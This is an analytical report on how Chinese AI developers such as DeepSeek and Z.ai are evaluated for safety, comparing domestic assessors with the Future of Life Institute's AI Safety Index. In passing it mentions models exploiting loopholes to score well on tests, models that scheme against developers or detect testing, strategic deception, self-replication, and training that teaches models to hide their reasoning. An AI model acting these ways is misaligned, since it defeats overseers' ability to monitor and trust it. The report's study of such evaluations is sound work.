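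CAICT is changing the subjects it examines. In its November 2025 report, it gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it judged the harm very severe but unlikely soon. The report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks. Three months later, CAICT released version 2.0 of its benchmark, which adds deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Its first results of 2026 covered agents that run on phones and other devices, and the test categories announced for the first half of the year included only part of the new list. It is too early to credit CAICT with testing the new risks based only on a plan.

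Nearly all the assessments in these rounds are tests of models or products. The 2026 programme includes an assessment of how trustworthy a company's platform for developing large models is, which comes closer to examining the company's practices. Customers could learn something about a company's engineering from a certificate for such a platform, but little about how the company handles dangerous capabilities.

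### Reports on frontier risks

Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for the dangers that the filing leaves out. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, together with evaluation results. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the assessment in February 2026.

The first assessment covered cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research without human control, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between models. The laboratory set two thresholds for each risk, a "yellow line" and a higher "red line". A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where routine deployment with continuous monitoring is acceptable. A model between the lines is in the yellow zone, where the developer should strengthen safeguards and control deployment. Development or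 deployment should stop if a model crosses the red line. All the recent frontier models tested were in the green or yellow zones.

These zones resemble the thresholds in a company's safety framework and indicate what a developer should do next. To rate a company's practices after a yellow result, the laboratory would have to ask the company what it had done in response and publish the answer.

Researchers from the laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also built PACEbench, a test of cyberattacks against networks of several machines, some with real defences. In 2025 they tested seven frontier models, which completed some simple tasks but did much worse on complex networks. None got past the defences. The researchers concluded that current models were not yet a significant threat in real cyberattacks. That conclusion is already dated, since Kimi K3 has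 now completed UK AISI's simulated network attack, although that test had no active defenders.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, under Yi Zeng, has published a tool for auditing the security of the AI agent OpenClaw. Zeng's group also produced ForesightSafety Bench, which reports unfavourable results for named Chinese models. It gives contrasting jailbreak results for two versions of DeepSeek's V3.2.

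Zeng does grade the safety practices of Chinese companies, but for an American organisation, the Future of Life Institute, as a member of its AI Safety Index panel. The institute averages his grades with those of the other reviewers and keeps each reviewer's marks confidential. The expertise to rate Chinese developers evidently exists in Beijing, but in this case the public sees only an average, published in the United States, in which Zeng's grades count for a seventh or less.

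Concordia AI runs the domestic project that most resembles the index in form. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform began in 2025 with models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes it as the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The platform covers cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, and tracks model families over time, including those of DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax. Concordia built it because companies' self-assessments lack independent verification and one-off tests by others don't show trends.

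Later editions have been less reassuring. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* summarised the report for the first quarter of 2026 as showing that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety on loss of control was stagnating. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026, and in August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. A rise in such an index is a warning about the models, but it could result from greater capability even at a company whose safety work had improved.

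Concordia is also the source of much of what English-language readers know about Chinese AI safety, including CAICT's results and the new TC260 working group. Its accounts are detailed and often critical, but Concordia works alongside the other Chinese assessors it describes and was Shanghai AI Laboratory's partner on the risk framework.

### University tests of DeepSeek

Academic researchers have the most freedom to name a model, and they tend to look for specific flaws. A group at Peking University found that DeepSeek's R1 could get stuck in endless reasoning when given a harmless prompt, "the distance between two paths in a tree", or random garbled characters. An attacker could use such a flaw to waste a provider's computing power, so it is a security problem, though a much less serious one than a model helping with a weapon.

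Such work shows that Chinese researchers can publicly criticise a prominent Chinese company's model. Evidence about DeepSeek's practices would include whether it had a channel for receiving the report and how quickly it acted.

### Whether anyone in China grades companies

The table sets the domestic bodies side by side. "Names" means that a reader can connect a result to a particular company's model.

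| Body | What it examines | Names the developer? | What it publishes | Practices or models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators, through the filing | Training data, answers, some internal procedures | Yes, in approvals | Approval, without scores | Both |
| AI Industry Alliance | Companies' promises | Yes, as signatories | Commitments | Practices, but without grades |
| CAICT | Coding models, agents, platforms | Seldom | Ratings, mostly anonymous | Mainly models |
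| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Frontier risks | Yes | Technical reports | Models |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Model safety, agent security | Yes | Benchmark results, audit tool | Models |
| Concordia AI | Four catastrophic risks | Yes | Regular monitoring reports | Models |
| Peking University researchers | Flaws in R1 | Yes | Research findings | Models |
| Fangcun AI | A DeepSeek model | Yes | Evaluation report | Models |

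None of these bodies appears to publish grades of individual companies' safety practices, though observers abroad could have missed a rating published in Chinese. The bodies in the table are the most likely sources of such grades. The regulators examine practices but don't publish scores, the alliance publishes promises without grading them, and the others grade models rather than company practices.

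Foreign organizations do not dominate model testing. Chinese assessors have tested some models and risks that the American and British government testers, CAISI and UK AISI, have not. CAICT tested nine Alibaba models, while none of the six CAISI and UK AISI evaluations covers any. Shanghai AI Laboratory examined self-replication and collusion, which those six evaluations also omit. CAISI and UK AISI attribute results more clearly than CAICT does, because their readers know which company's model produced each result.

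Observers explain the lack of published practice ratings in several ways. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that China's leading laboratories generally treat safety as compliance, and that regulators concentrate on information security and content rather than catastrophic misuse. Several people interviewed there also blamed US restrictions on computing power for leaving laboratories with fewer resources for testing. That explanation suits the companies, and outsiders would find it hard to check. AI Safety in China reported CAICT's view that Chinese evaluations focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, points to limited disclosure, since many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal tests and the rules require them to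 report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

Colville gives an example of how this can affect even a company that wants to disclose more. Z.ai had published a ledger on its website of software vulnerabilities found by its GLM-5.3 model, and claimed that it listed only vulnerabilities that were already public. The ledger later disappeared, and Z.ai now says on the site that future findings will go through state vulnerability databases. Both the Future of Life Institute and any Chinese organisation that wanted to grade Z.ai on disclosure would have lost one of their few sources.

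## What a low grade does and does not show

The panel for the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index mostly graded what companies had published, so it is hard to tell from the grades how well a company manages risk. Readers who see an F beside DeepSeek's name will probably still conclude that the company handles risk badly, and press coverage encourages this. The Independent reported that most AI companies in the December edition were failing to manage catastrophic risks and that Chinese companies had the lowest overall grades, although Z.ai scored 1.12, slightly more than Meta's 1.10.

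Inferring weak safety practices from a low grade requires assuming that what a company publishes reflects what it does, that the indicators measure safety rather than how American companies organise themselves, and that the panel holds every company to the same standard. These assumptions are more accurate for some parts of the grade than for others.

### Silence and poor practice

In its 2026 list of limitations, the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation, because companies control what they disclose. For example, companies rarely reveal what they spend on protecting their model weights from theft, so the index leaves this spending out. The omission probably helps DeepSeek and Z.ai, which give their flagship weights away, because closed developers get no credit for spending heavily to protect theirs. On its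 web page for the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) named limited disclosure as a cause of the widest gaps between companies.

A company's public record can understate or overstate its safety practices. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' conduct, and called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models came close to dangerous thresholds. Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Some of the gap in grades between these companies and the Chinese ones therefore reflects a difference in promises, which companies may not keep.

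A company may also do more than it publishes. The institute printed one set of survey answers under Alibaba Cloud, though they probably came from Z.ai. These answers describe a named incident commander, a 24-hour duty roster, and agreed contacts at government agencies. A reviewer might never have found these arrangements in public documents, but they are still the company's own claims.

Not answering the survey does not by itself lead to a low grade. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 AI Safety Index, Anthropic ranked first without answering, while Zhipu AI answered and got an F. Reviewers could grade Anthropic without its answers because it had already published a great deal.

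#### Evidence that can separate the two

Z.ai admitted that it did no external testing before release. For DeepSeek, the evidence sheet's row on such testing reads "No public mention", so the panel did not know whether DeepSeek had done any. Both companies still got an F in Risk Assessment, which gives a company little reason to answer candidly when the answer is unflattering.

Outsiders sometimes find a gap by trying to use a procedure that ought to exist. When researchers at Wiz found DeepSeek's exposed database in 2025, they couldn't find a security contact, so they sent bulk emails and guessed at LinkedIn profiles. The Future of Life Institute includes this detail in its evidence on incidents. The missing contact is much better evidence of weak practice than a missing policy document, because someone needed a contact and couldn't find one. DeepSeek closed the database quickly, so its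 staff could at least act once they knew about the problem.

Tests of released models do not rely on company documents, but their results can contradict a company's grade. iAfrica reported that in Gray Swan's tests, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes to score well at a rate of 62.8%, worse than the 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, although Google DeepMind has a C in the July 2026 index and xAI has an F. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in content. One company can evidently release both a well-protected model and a badly behaved one, so a single test is a poor check on a company-wide grade.

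None of this evidence can show whether DeepSeek ran dangerous-capability evaluations on V4 and did not publish the results. Finding out would require access to internal records and staff, as in the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose.

#### Whether silence is itself a fault

The index's penalty for non-disclosure is partly deliberate. The Future of Life Institute says it aims to foster transparency and to help the public tell "genuine safety measures from empty commitments". People outside a company bear much of the risk from its models and cannot judge that risk without information. They can also hold the company to a threshold later if it has published one.

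Companies have one good reason to say little, because the details of a test for biological weapons risk could help someone build such a weapon. That justifies withholding the questions and answers, but not concealing whether a test took place or whether the model passed.

A better defence of the Chinese developers is that American companies withhold different information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts or dataset sizes, according to Fudan University's summary of the *2026 AI Index Report*, which is separate from the AI Safety Index. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without training code. Anyone can download DeepSeek's V4 and count its parameters. How open a company looks depends on which disclosures an assessor counts, and the AI Safety Index gives more weight to policies and test reports than to technical openness.

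When a developer releases powerful weights it cannot recall, saying whether it tested them first takes little effort and matters a great deal. Staying silent is a failure of disclosure, but it does not show that the tests never happened.

### Safety or an American way of organising it

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu AI and DeepSeek failing grades in its index but warned that its "rather Western-centric" method might have lowered their scores. The institute said the index gave credit for self-governance and information-sharing, which were far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that companies in China had less incentive to regulate themselves because the country already regulated generative AI. It added that language barriers might have affected the evidence and that several indicators had limited applicability to Chinese companies. It advised readers to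 treat the results as "one input among many".

The 2026 edition's list of limitations no longer contains that passage, although the institute still asks for advice on making comparisons between countries fairer. The objection remains relevant to many of the 37 indicators, which fall roughly into these groups:

| What the indicator looks for | Examples | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Something that matters under any legal system | Dangerous-capability evaluations, outside testing, safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, research on controlling advanced models, treatment of staff who raise concerns | 21 |
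| A document or legal form that is more common in the West | Safety framework, published whistleblowing policy, company structure, system prompt | 10 |
| Participation in a foreign scheme, a policy debate or the institute's own survey | G7 reporting, the EU code of practice, the Seoul commitments, positions on AI safety laws | 6 |

Some of these could reasonably go in another row, but the table shows where the objection is strongest. Company structure is the clearest example. In 2025 the institute credited Anthropic for being a public benefit corporation, a legal form in the US that commits a company to a public purpose as well as profit. A Chinese company cannot simply copy this legal form, but it could give its safety staff the power to stop a release.

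All six indicators in the last row are among the ten in Information Sharing. China is not a member of the G7. The policy indicator could in principle reward the Chinese companies that helped draft their national standard, but in their published comments reviewers focus on bills in California and Illinois. Another indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The call takes a position on what the law should be, and a careful developer could reject it. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, these six would account for a tenth of the overall grade.

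American AI companies do not generally publish whistleblowing policies either. Of the nine companies in the 2026 index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published one. A year earlier, OpenAI was the only one of seven, and it published its policy after news reports about the restrictive terms it imposed on staff. American companies have also not always scored higher in the Governance and Accountability domain, which contains these indicators. In July 2025 the panel gave Zhipu AI and DeepSeek a D+ there, above Google DeepMind's D and Meta's D-. An engineer in any country who discovers that a model is dangerous needs someone to tell, though a published policy is only one way to arrange that.

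#### How much of the gap the objection could explain

Fifteen of the 16 indicators in the table's last two rows are in the Safety Frameworks, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing domains. Anthropic leads Z.ai by 1.78 points overall, and these three domains account for between 56% and 73% of that lead. The estimate is rough because the domain scores are published only as letter grades.

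Someone who rejected all three domains as unfair could therefore dismiss more than half of the gap. Over the other three domains, Anthropic would still lead Z.ai by an average of 1.0 to 1.6 points, or at least about a full letter grade. Part of that lead comes from Risk Assessment, where the evidence also depends on what companies publish. In Current Harms, which relies most on outside tests and recorded incidents, Anthropic has a B- and Z.ai a C-.

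Chinese officials would have trouble dismissing the testing indicators as foreign concerns. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen matters as much in Hangzhou as in San Francisco. The Future of Life Institute's notes on Chinese law cite a draft standard from Shanghai that lists malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among the high-risk capabilities of large models.

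#### Whether Chinese law takes the place of company policy

A defender of the Chinese companies could accept that these dangers are real but argue that the state handles them, so companies do not need their own policies. The institute made a similar argument in its 2025 caveat. Its 2026 notes undermine this argument for the gravest risks, which no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses. The argument is stronger for privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content, where the law is specific.

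The 2025 caveat also contrasted China with the United States and Britain, which then had no comparable rules for frontier AI. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require large developers to report on their risk assessments, and the institute says the leading American companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Yet it tells only the Chinese companies that their ratings largely reflect regulation rather than leadership. This difference in treatment is partly fair, because several American companies had published frameworks before these laws existed, but it will become less fair as more of what American companies publish becomes compulsory.

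### Whether the panel applies one standard

Reviewers who knew nothing of Chinese law could mistake compliance for inaction. The Future of Life Institute tries to prevent this with a briefing at the front of the evidence sheets and a shorter one in each domain. The main briefing sorts Chinese instruments into five kinds: national law, local law, voluntary technical standards, drafts, and strategic guidance. According to the briefing, companies often follow non-binding standards and even drafts, because regulators refer to the standards and the drafts signal upcoming rules. The briefing suggests that this may partly explain why Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments.

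The institute leaves reviewers to judge whether companies are more likely to keep their own promises, which are common in the United States, or to follow drafts and standards not yet in force, which are common in China. It says the answer isn't obvious. A reviewer who trusts promises more will give the American companies higher grades on the same evidence.

The briefing can change how a reviewer reads the evidence, but the grading scale is not adjusted for where a company is based. The layout may also influence reviewers slightly. In Risk Assessment, the sheets show the relevant parts of the EU code and US state laws beside individual indicators, but the Chinese rules only in the summary at the front.

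#### The reviewers

Yi Zeng, the only reviewer based outside North America and Britain, can do little alone to change a result. If all seven reviewers graded a domain, and he gave a Chinese company an A while the other six gave it an F, the average would be 0.57, still an F.

Zeng's presence may, however, affect the other panelists' grades as well as the average. The July 2025 panel had six members, none from China. By December 2025 Zeng had joined, and the institute had added the briefing on Chinese law. Between those editions Z.ai's score rose from 0.62 to 1.12 and DeepSeek's from 0.37 to 1.02, while Anthropic's rose by only 0.03 and Meta's by 0.04. We would expect this pattern if better knowledge of China had raised the Chinese companies' grades, but it is not proof, because the models and some indicators also changed. In July 2026, with Zeng and the briefing still in place, both Chinese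 companies' scores fell, DeepSeek's almost to its July 2025 level. Still, the panel and its briefing may be able to move a Chinese company's score by half a point, which was enough to separate an F from a D.

#### The sources

The 2025 warning about language barriers applies less to the 2026 edition, which links to some Chinese-language pages, including Z.ai's privacy policy. But the institute still relied heavily on English-language outlets such as Wired, Reuters and Forbes for incidents at the Chinese companies. Gaps in Chinese-language research could lower these companies' grades by leaving out safety work they described only in Chinese, or raise them by leaving out incidents that only the Chinese press reported.

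#### The institute's own cause

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the subject it grades. Its home page carries the slogan "Fighting for a human future", invites visitors to take action and lists a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" among its recent projects. Some reviewers are also involved in advocacy. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which advocates AI regulation, and David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk.

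This outlook probably affects what the index measures more than which country does well. The institute says leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address existential-risk strategy, but Existential Safety makes up a sixth of the index's overall grade. The domain lowers every company's overall grade, and the highest grade in it is a D+, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI. Without it, Anthropic would rise to a B-, while Z.ai would get either a D- or a D. Removing the domain closest to the institute's cause would therefore not narrow the gap with China.

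The reviewers do not all share the institute's priorities. One wrote that the Current Harms domain was "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". Another complained of an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and said that companies did not discuss how they chose which risks to test for. These are disagreements about what safety includes, and a company's grade depends partly on the reviewers' views.

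#### The charge of national bias

In the 2026 results, the American company xAI and France's Mistral finished below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which does not fit a simple charge of bias against China. Mistral came last, although the European Union is a leader in AI safety regulation. The panel was also harsh about the top scorer, Anthropic. One reviewer judged that the company's retreat from its own framework had undermined such frameworks across the industry.

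These results do not rule out a smaller bias. The panel could have marked each Chinese company down by 0.2 and still placed Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud above xAI. The institute could publish each reviewer's grades without names, or at least their spread, so that readers could check. The charge of bias would be much weaker if the seven reviewers, including Zeng, largely agreed on DeepSeek, while readers could discount the F if one or two outliers had produced it.

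### What would raise or lower confidence in a grade

The same F can rest on very different evidence, so the individual findings deserve different levels of confidence:

| Finding | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai commissioned no outside testing before release | The company's own survey answer | Weak practice, with high confidence |
| DeepSeek had no security contact that researchers could find in 2025 | Researchers who tried to report a leak | Weak practice at that time, with high confidence |
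| DeepSeek's V4 Pro resists jailbreaks less well than most rivals | A public benchmark | Weak safeguards in the model, and less certainly a weak process behind it |
| DeepSeek reports no dangerous-capability evaluations of V4 | No mention in its documents | Poor disclosure, but little about whether it ran any |
| Alibaba Cloud has no public whistleblowing policy | No published document | Poor disclosure, but little about how staff can raise concerns |

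A grade deserves more trust when an assessor with its own evidence reaches a similar result, and when the grade stays about the same after the reviewers change. It deserves less when the evidence concerns different versions of a model, or when two companies' scores are as close as those of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which differ by 0.01. An F based mainly on blank entries is also easier to overturn than one based on recorded failures, because a single new document could be enough.

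A company could provide the most decisive evidence of what its low grade reflects by opening its records. If DeepSeek released dated reports of dangerous-capability evaluations that it had run on V4 before launch, and outsiders could confirm the dates, its F in Risk Assessment would have reflected secrecy rather than a lack of testing. If the records showed that testing began only after the grade came out, the panel would have been right about the company's practice as well as its disclosure.

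## How Chinese companies respond to foreign assessors

A Chinese developer that receives questions or a poor grade from abroad can answer, stay silent, dispute the findings, publish more about its work, or change its practices. Some of these responses are more useful to the public than others. Outsiders may be unable to check a survey answer, while a change in practice can reduce risk even if the company never mentions it. A company may also respond differently to different organizations. DeepSeek has ignored the AI Safety Index survey, answered a scientific journal's referees in detail, and told an Italian regulator that European law did not apply to it.

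### Who answers the survey

The Future of Life Institute's survey takes little work to answer. The institute sends each company a personal link that colleagues can share. Most questions are multiple choice, and companies may skip any question. The institute publishes all answers in full, so it asks companies not to include confidential information. A company could therefore protect its secrets by leaving some questions blank and answering the rest.

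The table compares the three Chinese companies with xAI, the American company whose behaviour has changed most recently.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Answered | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | Silent | Silent |
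| xAI | Answered | Answered | Answered | Silent |

In December 2025 five of the eight companies answered, according to Fortune (2025), and Cumming called the participation "a win for transparency". In July 2026 five of nine answered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Axios reported that the other four, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, had not responded.

A company's nationality does not reliably predict whether it answers. Z.ai has taken part in every edition, while Anthropic did not answer in July 2025. In 2026, two of the three Chinese companies did not answer, compared with two of the six others, but the sample is too small for the difference to mean much.

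Z.ai also signed the Seoul commitments, and its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute found that staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the call, but none of those companies' leaders had. Zhang's signature reflects his stated views rather than Z.ai's testing, but it makes the company's willingness to answer less surprising.

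It is harder to tell why DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not respond. Either company may see no benefit in helping an American advocacy group grade it, or may not want to publish an embarrassing "no". DeepSeek may also have had nobody responsible for such requests, which would fit with the trouble security researchers had finding a contact there in 2025. That explanation seems less likely for Alibaba Cloud, which is a large public cloud business.

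The scores give companies little reason to answer the survey. Taking part is one of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain, so not answering can directly lower a grade. But in July 2026 Z.ai, which answered, scored about the same overall as Alibaba Cloud, and both got a D in that domain. Reviewers found things to criticize as well as praise in Z.ai's answers.

### What Z.ai told the institute in 2026

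The institute printed the survey answers at the end of its July 2026 report, with one column for each company that responded. These are Z.ai's main answers:

| Subject | Z.ai's answer |
|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | It commissioned no independent organisation to test for dangerous capabilities |
| Safety framework | None published |
| Keeping advanced AI under control | It has an internal plan that it has not published |
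| Safety staff | A Safety Center with "10+" technical staff, working on immediate product safety |
| Models used inside the company | Formal risk management, less strict than for public releases |
| Emergencies | Tested procedures for withdrawing or restricting a model, and at least one full live drill in the past year |
| Whistleblowing | No changes since the previous year |

The answer on outside testing is the most credible, because a company has little reason to falsely admit something that makes it look worse. The favourable answers need more caution, because the Future of Life Institute could not verify them and Z.ai attached no documents to its claims about emergencies.

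#### Frameworks and plans

Z.ai chose the option "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The institute wrote that wording and offered it to every company, so "yet" isn't evidence of a new promise from Z.ai, although its Seoul pledge to publish a framework still stands.

The institute also asked whether companies had a plan to keep artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) controllable, safe and beneficial. Z.ai said it had an internal plan but had not published it because the field was developing rapidly and much about the solutions remained uncertain.

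This is a weak reason for publishing nothing, since a company can label a plan provisional and revise it. Z.ai was not the only company to answer that it had an internal plan. Anthropic did too, although it added a link to its compliance framework. OpenAI and Meta linked to public documents, but the institute still found no explicit strategy from OpenAI for ensuring control of AGI. Outsiders can at least criticise a published document, even if it falls short of a plan.

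#### Staff and research

The institute asked companies to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research. Z.ai listed only product safety work, such as jailbreak prevention, safety classifiers (filters that detect harmful content) and an online safety controller. It was the only respondent to give a number of technical safety staff. Its team may be small, but comparison is difficult because readers cannot tell how large the teams at OpenAI or Anthropic are.

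This answer fits the institute's count of publications on extreme risks, which is zero for Z.ai and DeepSeek, four for Alibaba Cloud and 46 for Anthropic. The count excludes work on ordinary product safety, so Z.ai may still do safety research, and the reviewers' praise for its proactive research probably refers to product safety.

Z.ai did take a position on one research question, about the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Developers can read this reasoning for signs of deception, but careless training may teach a model to hide what it is doing. Z.ai agreed that models should reason in ways people can understand and that developers should be cautious about training that encourages concealment. OpenAI endorsed only the second principle. Neither company endorsed a third, that developers should disclose the training pressures they apply to a model's reasoning.

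#### Internal use and emergencies

A model can cause harm before release if staff give it access to a company's internal systems. Z.ai said its internal risk management covers models that recognise when they are being tested, scheme against their developers, automate AI research or assist cyberattacks. The company said it filters misuse, keeps logs of all internal use for at least 30 days, checks them for abnormal activity, and monitors suspicious outputs in real time.

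Z.ai did not select one other safeguard on the list, which would let only staff with a legitimate research need access model versions without safety training. That could be a gap, since those versions are the easiest for an employee to misuse, or it could mean that Z.ai seldom makes them.

Z.ai selected every element the survey listed for emergencies. It claimed that within the past 12 months it had successfully tested its ability to return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. It also claimed to have tested rapid restrictions on particular capabilities, such as web browsing. The survey table lists these answers under Z.ai, which supports the view that the institute mistakenly printed them under Alibaba Cloud in its evidence on incidents.

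Z.ai's procedures could protect users of its own service, but the company cannot recall GLM models that people have already downloaded. For an open-weight developer, such procedures therefore matter less than testing before release. OpenAI gave readers more to check by describing a time it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model overly flattering.

#### Answers that are hard to place

Two more answers probably belong to Z.ai, but empty cells in the printed table make this uncertain. In one, the company reports a written policy of promptly notifying a regulator, but not the public, when testing shows that a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk. If this answer is Z.ai's, it is unclear how the policy works, because Z.ai has published no such threshold.

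The other answer is about a test in which developers deliberately train a model to excel at dangerous tasks. This test is especially relevant to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further. The respondent said it had done limited testing of this kind, covering deception and autonomy. However, the institute's evidence on Z.ai includes no evaluation of misalignment, which is some reason to doubt that the answer is Z.ai's.

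The list of models printed with the survey is also confusing. The institute asked about each company's most capable public model, but the list names GLM-4.6 for Z.ai and R1 for DeepSeek, while the reviewers graded GLM-5 and V4. The list also omits Mistral, which joined the index in 2026, so the institute probably reused it from an earlier edition. OpenAI and Google DeepMind named their newer models in their answers, but Z.ai answered only "no" on external testing, so readers cannot be sure whether it meant GLM-4.6 or GLM-5.

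### DeepSeek and the referees of *Nature*

DeepSeek was more forthcoming with *Nature* than with the institute. It submitted its paper on R1 in February 2025, a few weeks after releasing the model. The journal published the paper that September with the referees' reports and DeepSeek's replies, so readers can see what the referees asked for and how the paper changed.

According to a *Nature* editorial, referees said that DeepSeek's R1 manuscript lacked information about safety tests. For example, it gave no estimate of how easily someone could build an unsafe model from R1. DeepSeek responded by adding details, including a section on how it had evaluated the model's safety and how R1 compared with rival models.

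The published tests covered public safety benchmarks, DeepSeek's own set of questions, performance in many languages and resistance to jailbreaks. DeepSeek concluded that R1 alone had a moderate level of safety, comparable to the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and that the risk control system around its own service raised that level. It also acknowledged that jailbreaks made harmful answers much more likely.

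The *aiXamine* jailbreak scores support the comparison with GPT-4o, but not the claim about the risk control system.

The *Nature* review is good evidence that foreign scrutiny led a Chinese company to disclose more, because DeepSeek added material in response to a specific request from the referees. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek changed its practices. R1 had been public for months when the paper appeared, so the review could not have delayed its release. DeepSeek may also have run some of the tests before the referees asked, in which case the request changed only what the company published.

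The referees also had leverage that the institute lacks, because DeepSeek wanted to publish in a prestigious journal and the editors could reject the paper if the company's replies were inadequate. A company that ignores the institute's survey still appears in the index and may get much the same grade.

The additional openness was limited, since most of the added tests measured whether R1 gave harmful or biased answers rather than how much it could help a skilled attacker.

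### DeepSeek's unpublished tests

DeepSeek may do more testing than it reports. In September 2025 the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the company had evaluated its models for frontier risks, including self-replication and offensive cyber capabilities. The newspaper relied on an unnamed source, and DeepSeek did not publish the results.

If the report is accurate, DeepSeek may have run dangerous-capability evaluations even though the institute's entries for them read "Not Mentioned". But the report came out before V4, so it is not evidence that DeepSeek tested that model. Outsiders also cannot tell how difficult the tests were, or whether a bad result would have stopped a release.

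The report appeared two months after the institute first gave DeepSeek an F. That timing alone is poor evidence that the grade prompted the tests, because DeepSeek could have begun them earlier. Chinese authorities were also paying more attention to frontier risks, as TC260's governance framework from the same month shows.

### Foreign authorities with legal power

Privacy and consumer regulators, unlike the Future of Life Institute, can order a company to act. Two cases from 2025 suggest that DeepSeek takes foreign scrutiny more seriously when it could lose access to a market, though it did not always cooperate at first.

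#### Italy

In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, where it got the data, how it used them and whether it stored them in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found the reply completely insufficient, and on 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

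DeepSeek disputed the regulator's authority more than its privacy concerns. The argument was hard to reconcile with the service's earlier use in Italy, and it did not prevent the order.

DeepSeek was more cooperative with a different Italian body, the competition authority, which also protects consumers. In June 2025 the authority began investigating whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent false information. DeepSeek offered to make its warnings clearer and easier to find. The authority made those commitments binding and announced in January 2026 that it had closed the case.

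DeepSeek made the commitments in response to a specific foreign complaint, so the authority's influence is much clearer than that of a grade. They covered only what the company told users. A clearer warning may stop someone from relying on a false answer, but it does not make the model more accurate or harder to misuse.

#### South Korea

DeepSeek made a more substantial change in response to South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, which also questioned it in early 2025. The company appointed a representative in the country, acknowledged that it had not fully considered Korean privacy law, and suspended new downloads of its app in February on the commission's recommendation.

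The commission reported in April that DeepSeek had transferred users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. This included sending the text that people typed into the chatbot to a ByteDance affiliate. DeepSeek stopped transferring that text and revised its privacy policy, and it made the app available for download again later that month.

The commission identified a particular practice, DeepSeek ended it, and the app returned, so the change is unlikely to be a coincidence. Unlike an F from the institute, the suspension stopped new Korean users from downloading the app through the app stores until DeepSeek dealt with the problem, which gave the company a commercial reason to cooperate.

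The success of both countries' regulators shows that foreign pressure can change how DeepSeek handles data and informs users. It is only indirect evidence that similar pressure would lead the company to test for dangerous capabilities, because neither country's regulators were examining whether DeepSeek's models could help someone build a weapon or could escape human control.

#### The European Union

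The European Union's powers are closer to the subject of the index. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

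The EU's rules apply to foreign companies that offer models in the EU. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, even if they publish the weights. A Chinese developer that has ignored American requests for safety information could therefore receive a legally enforceable request from EU regulators.

Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the law. The Future of Life Institute recorded "No public stance" on the code for Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral had signed it, xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had declined. Companies that have not signed must still follow the law, so not signing is not evidence of a violation.

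The Commission can ask a company for information without announcing it, so Alibaba or DeepSeek could receive a request without the public learning of it right away. A published decision would be more informative, especially if it recorded whether the company had the required risk assessment before the Commission asked.

### How the companies treat Chinese regulators

Chinese developers can ignore foreign assessors much more easily than Chinese regulators, whose approval they need before offering a public chatbot. Once a service is running, the 2023 Interim Measures require its provider to remove unlawful content, retrain the model where necessary, and report the matter to the authorities.

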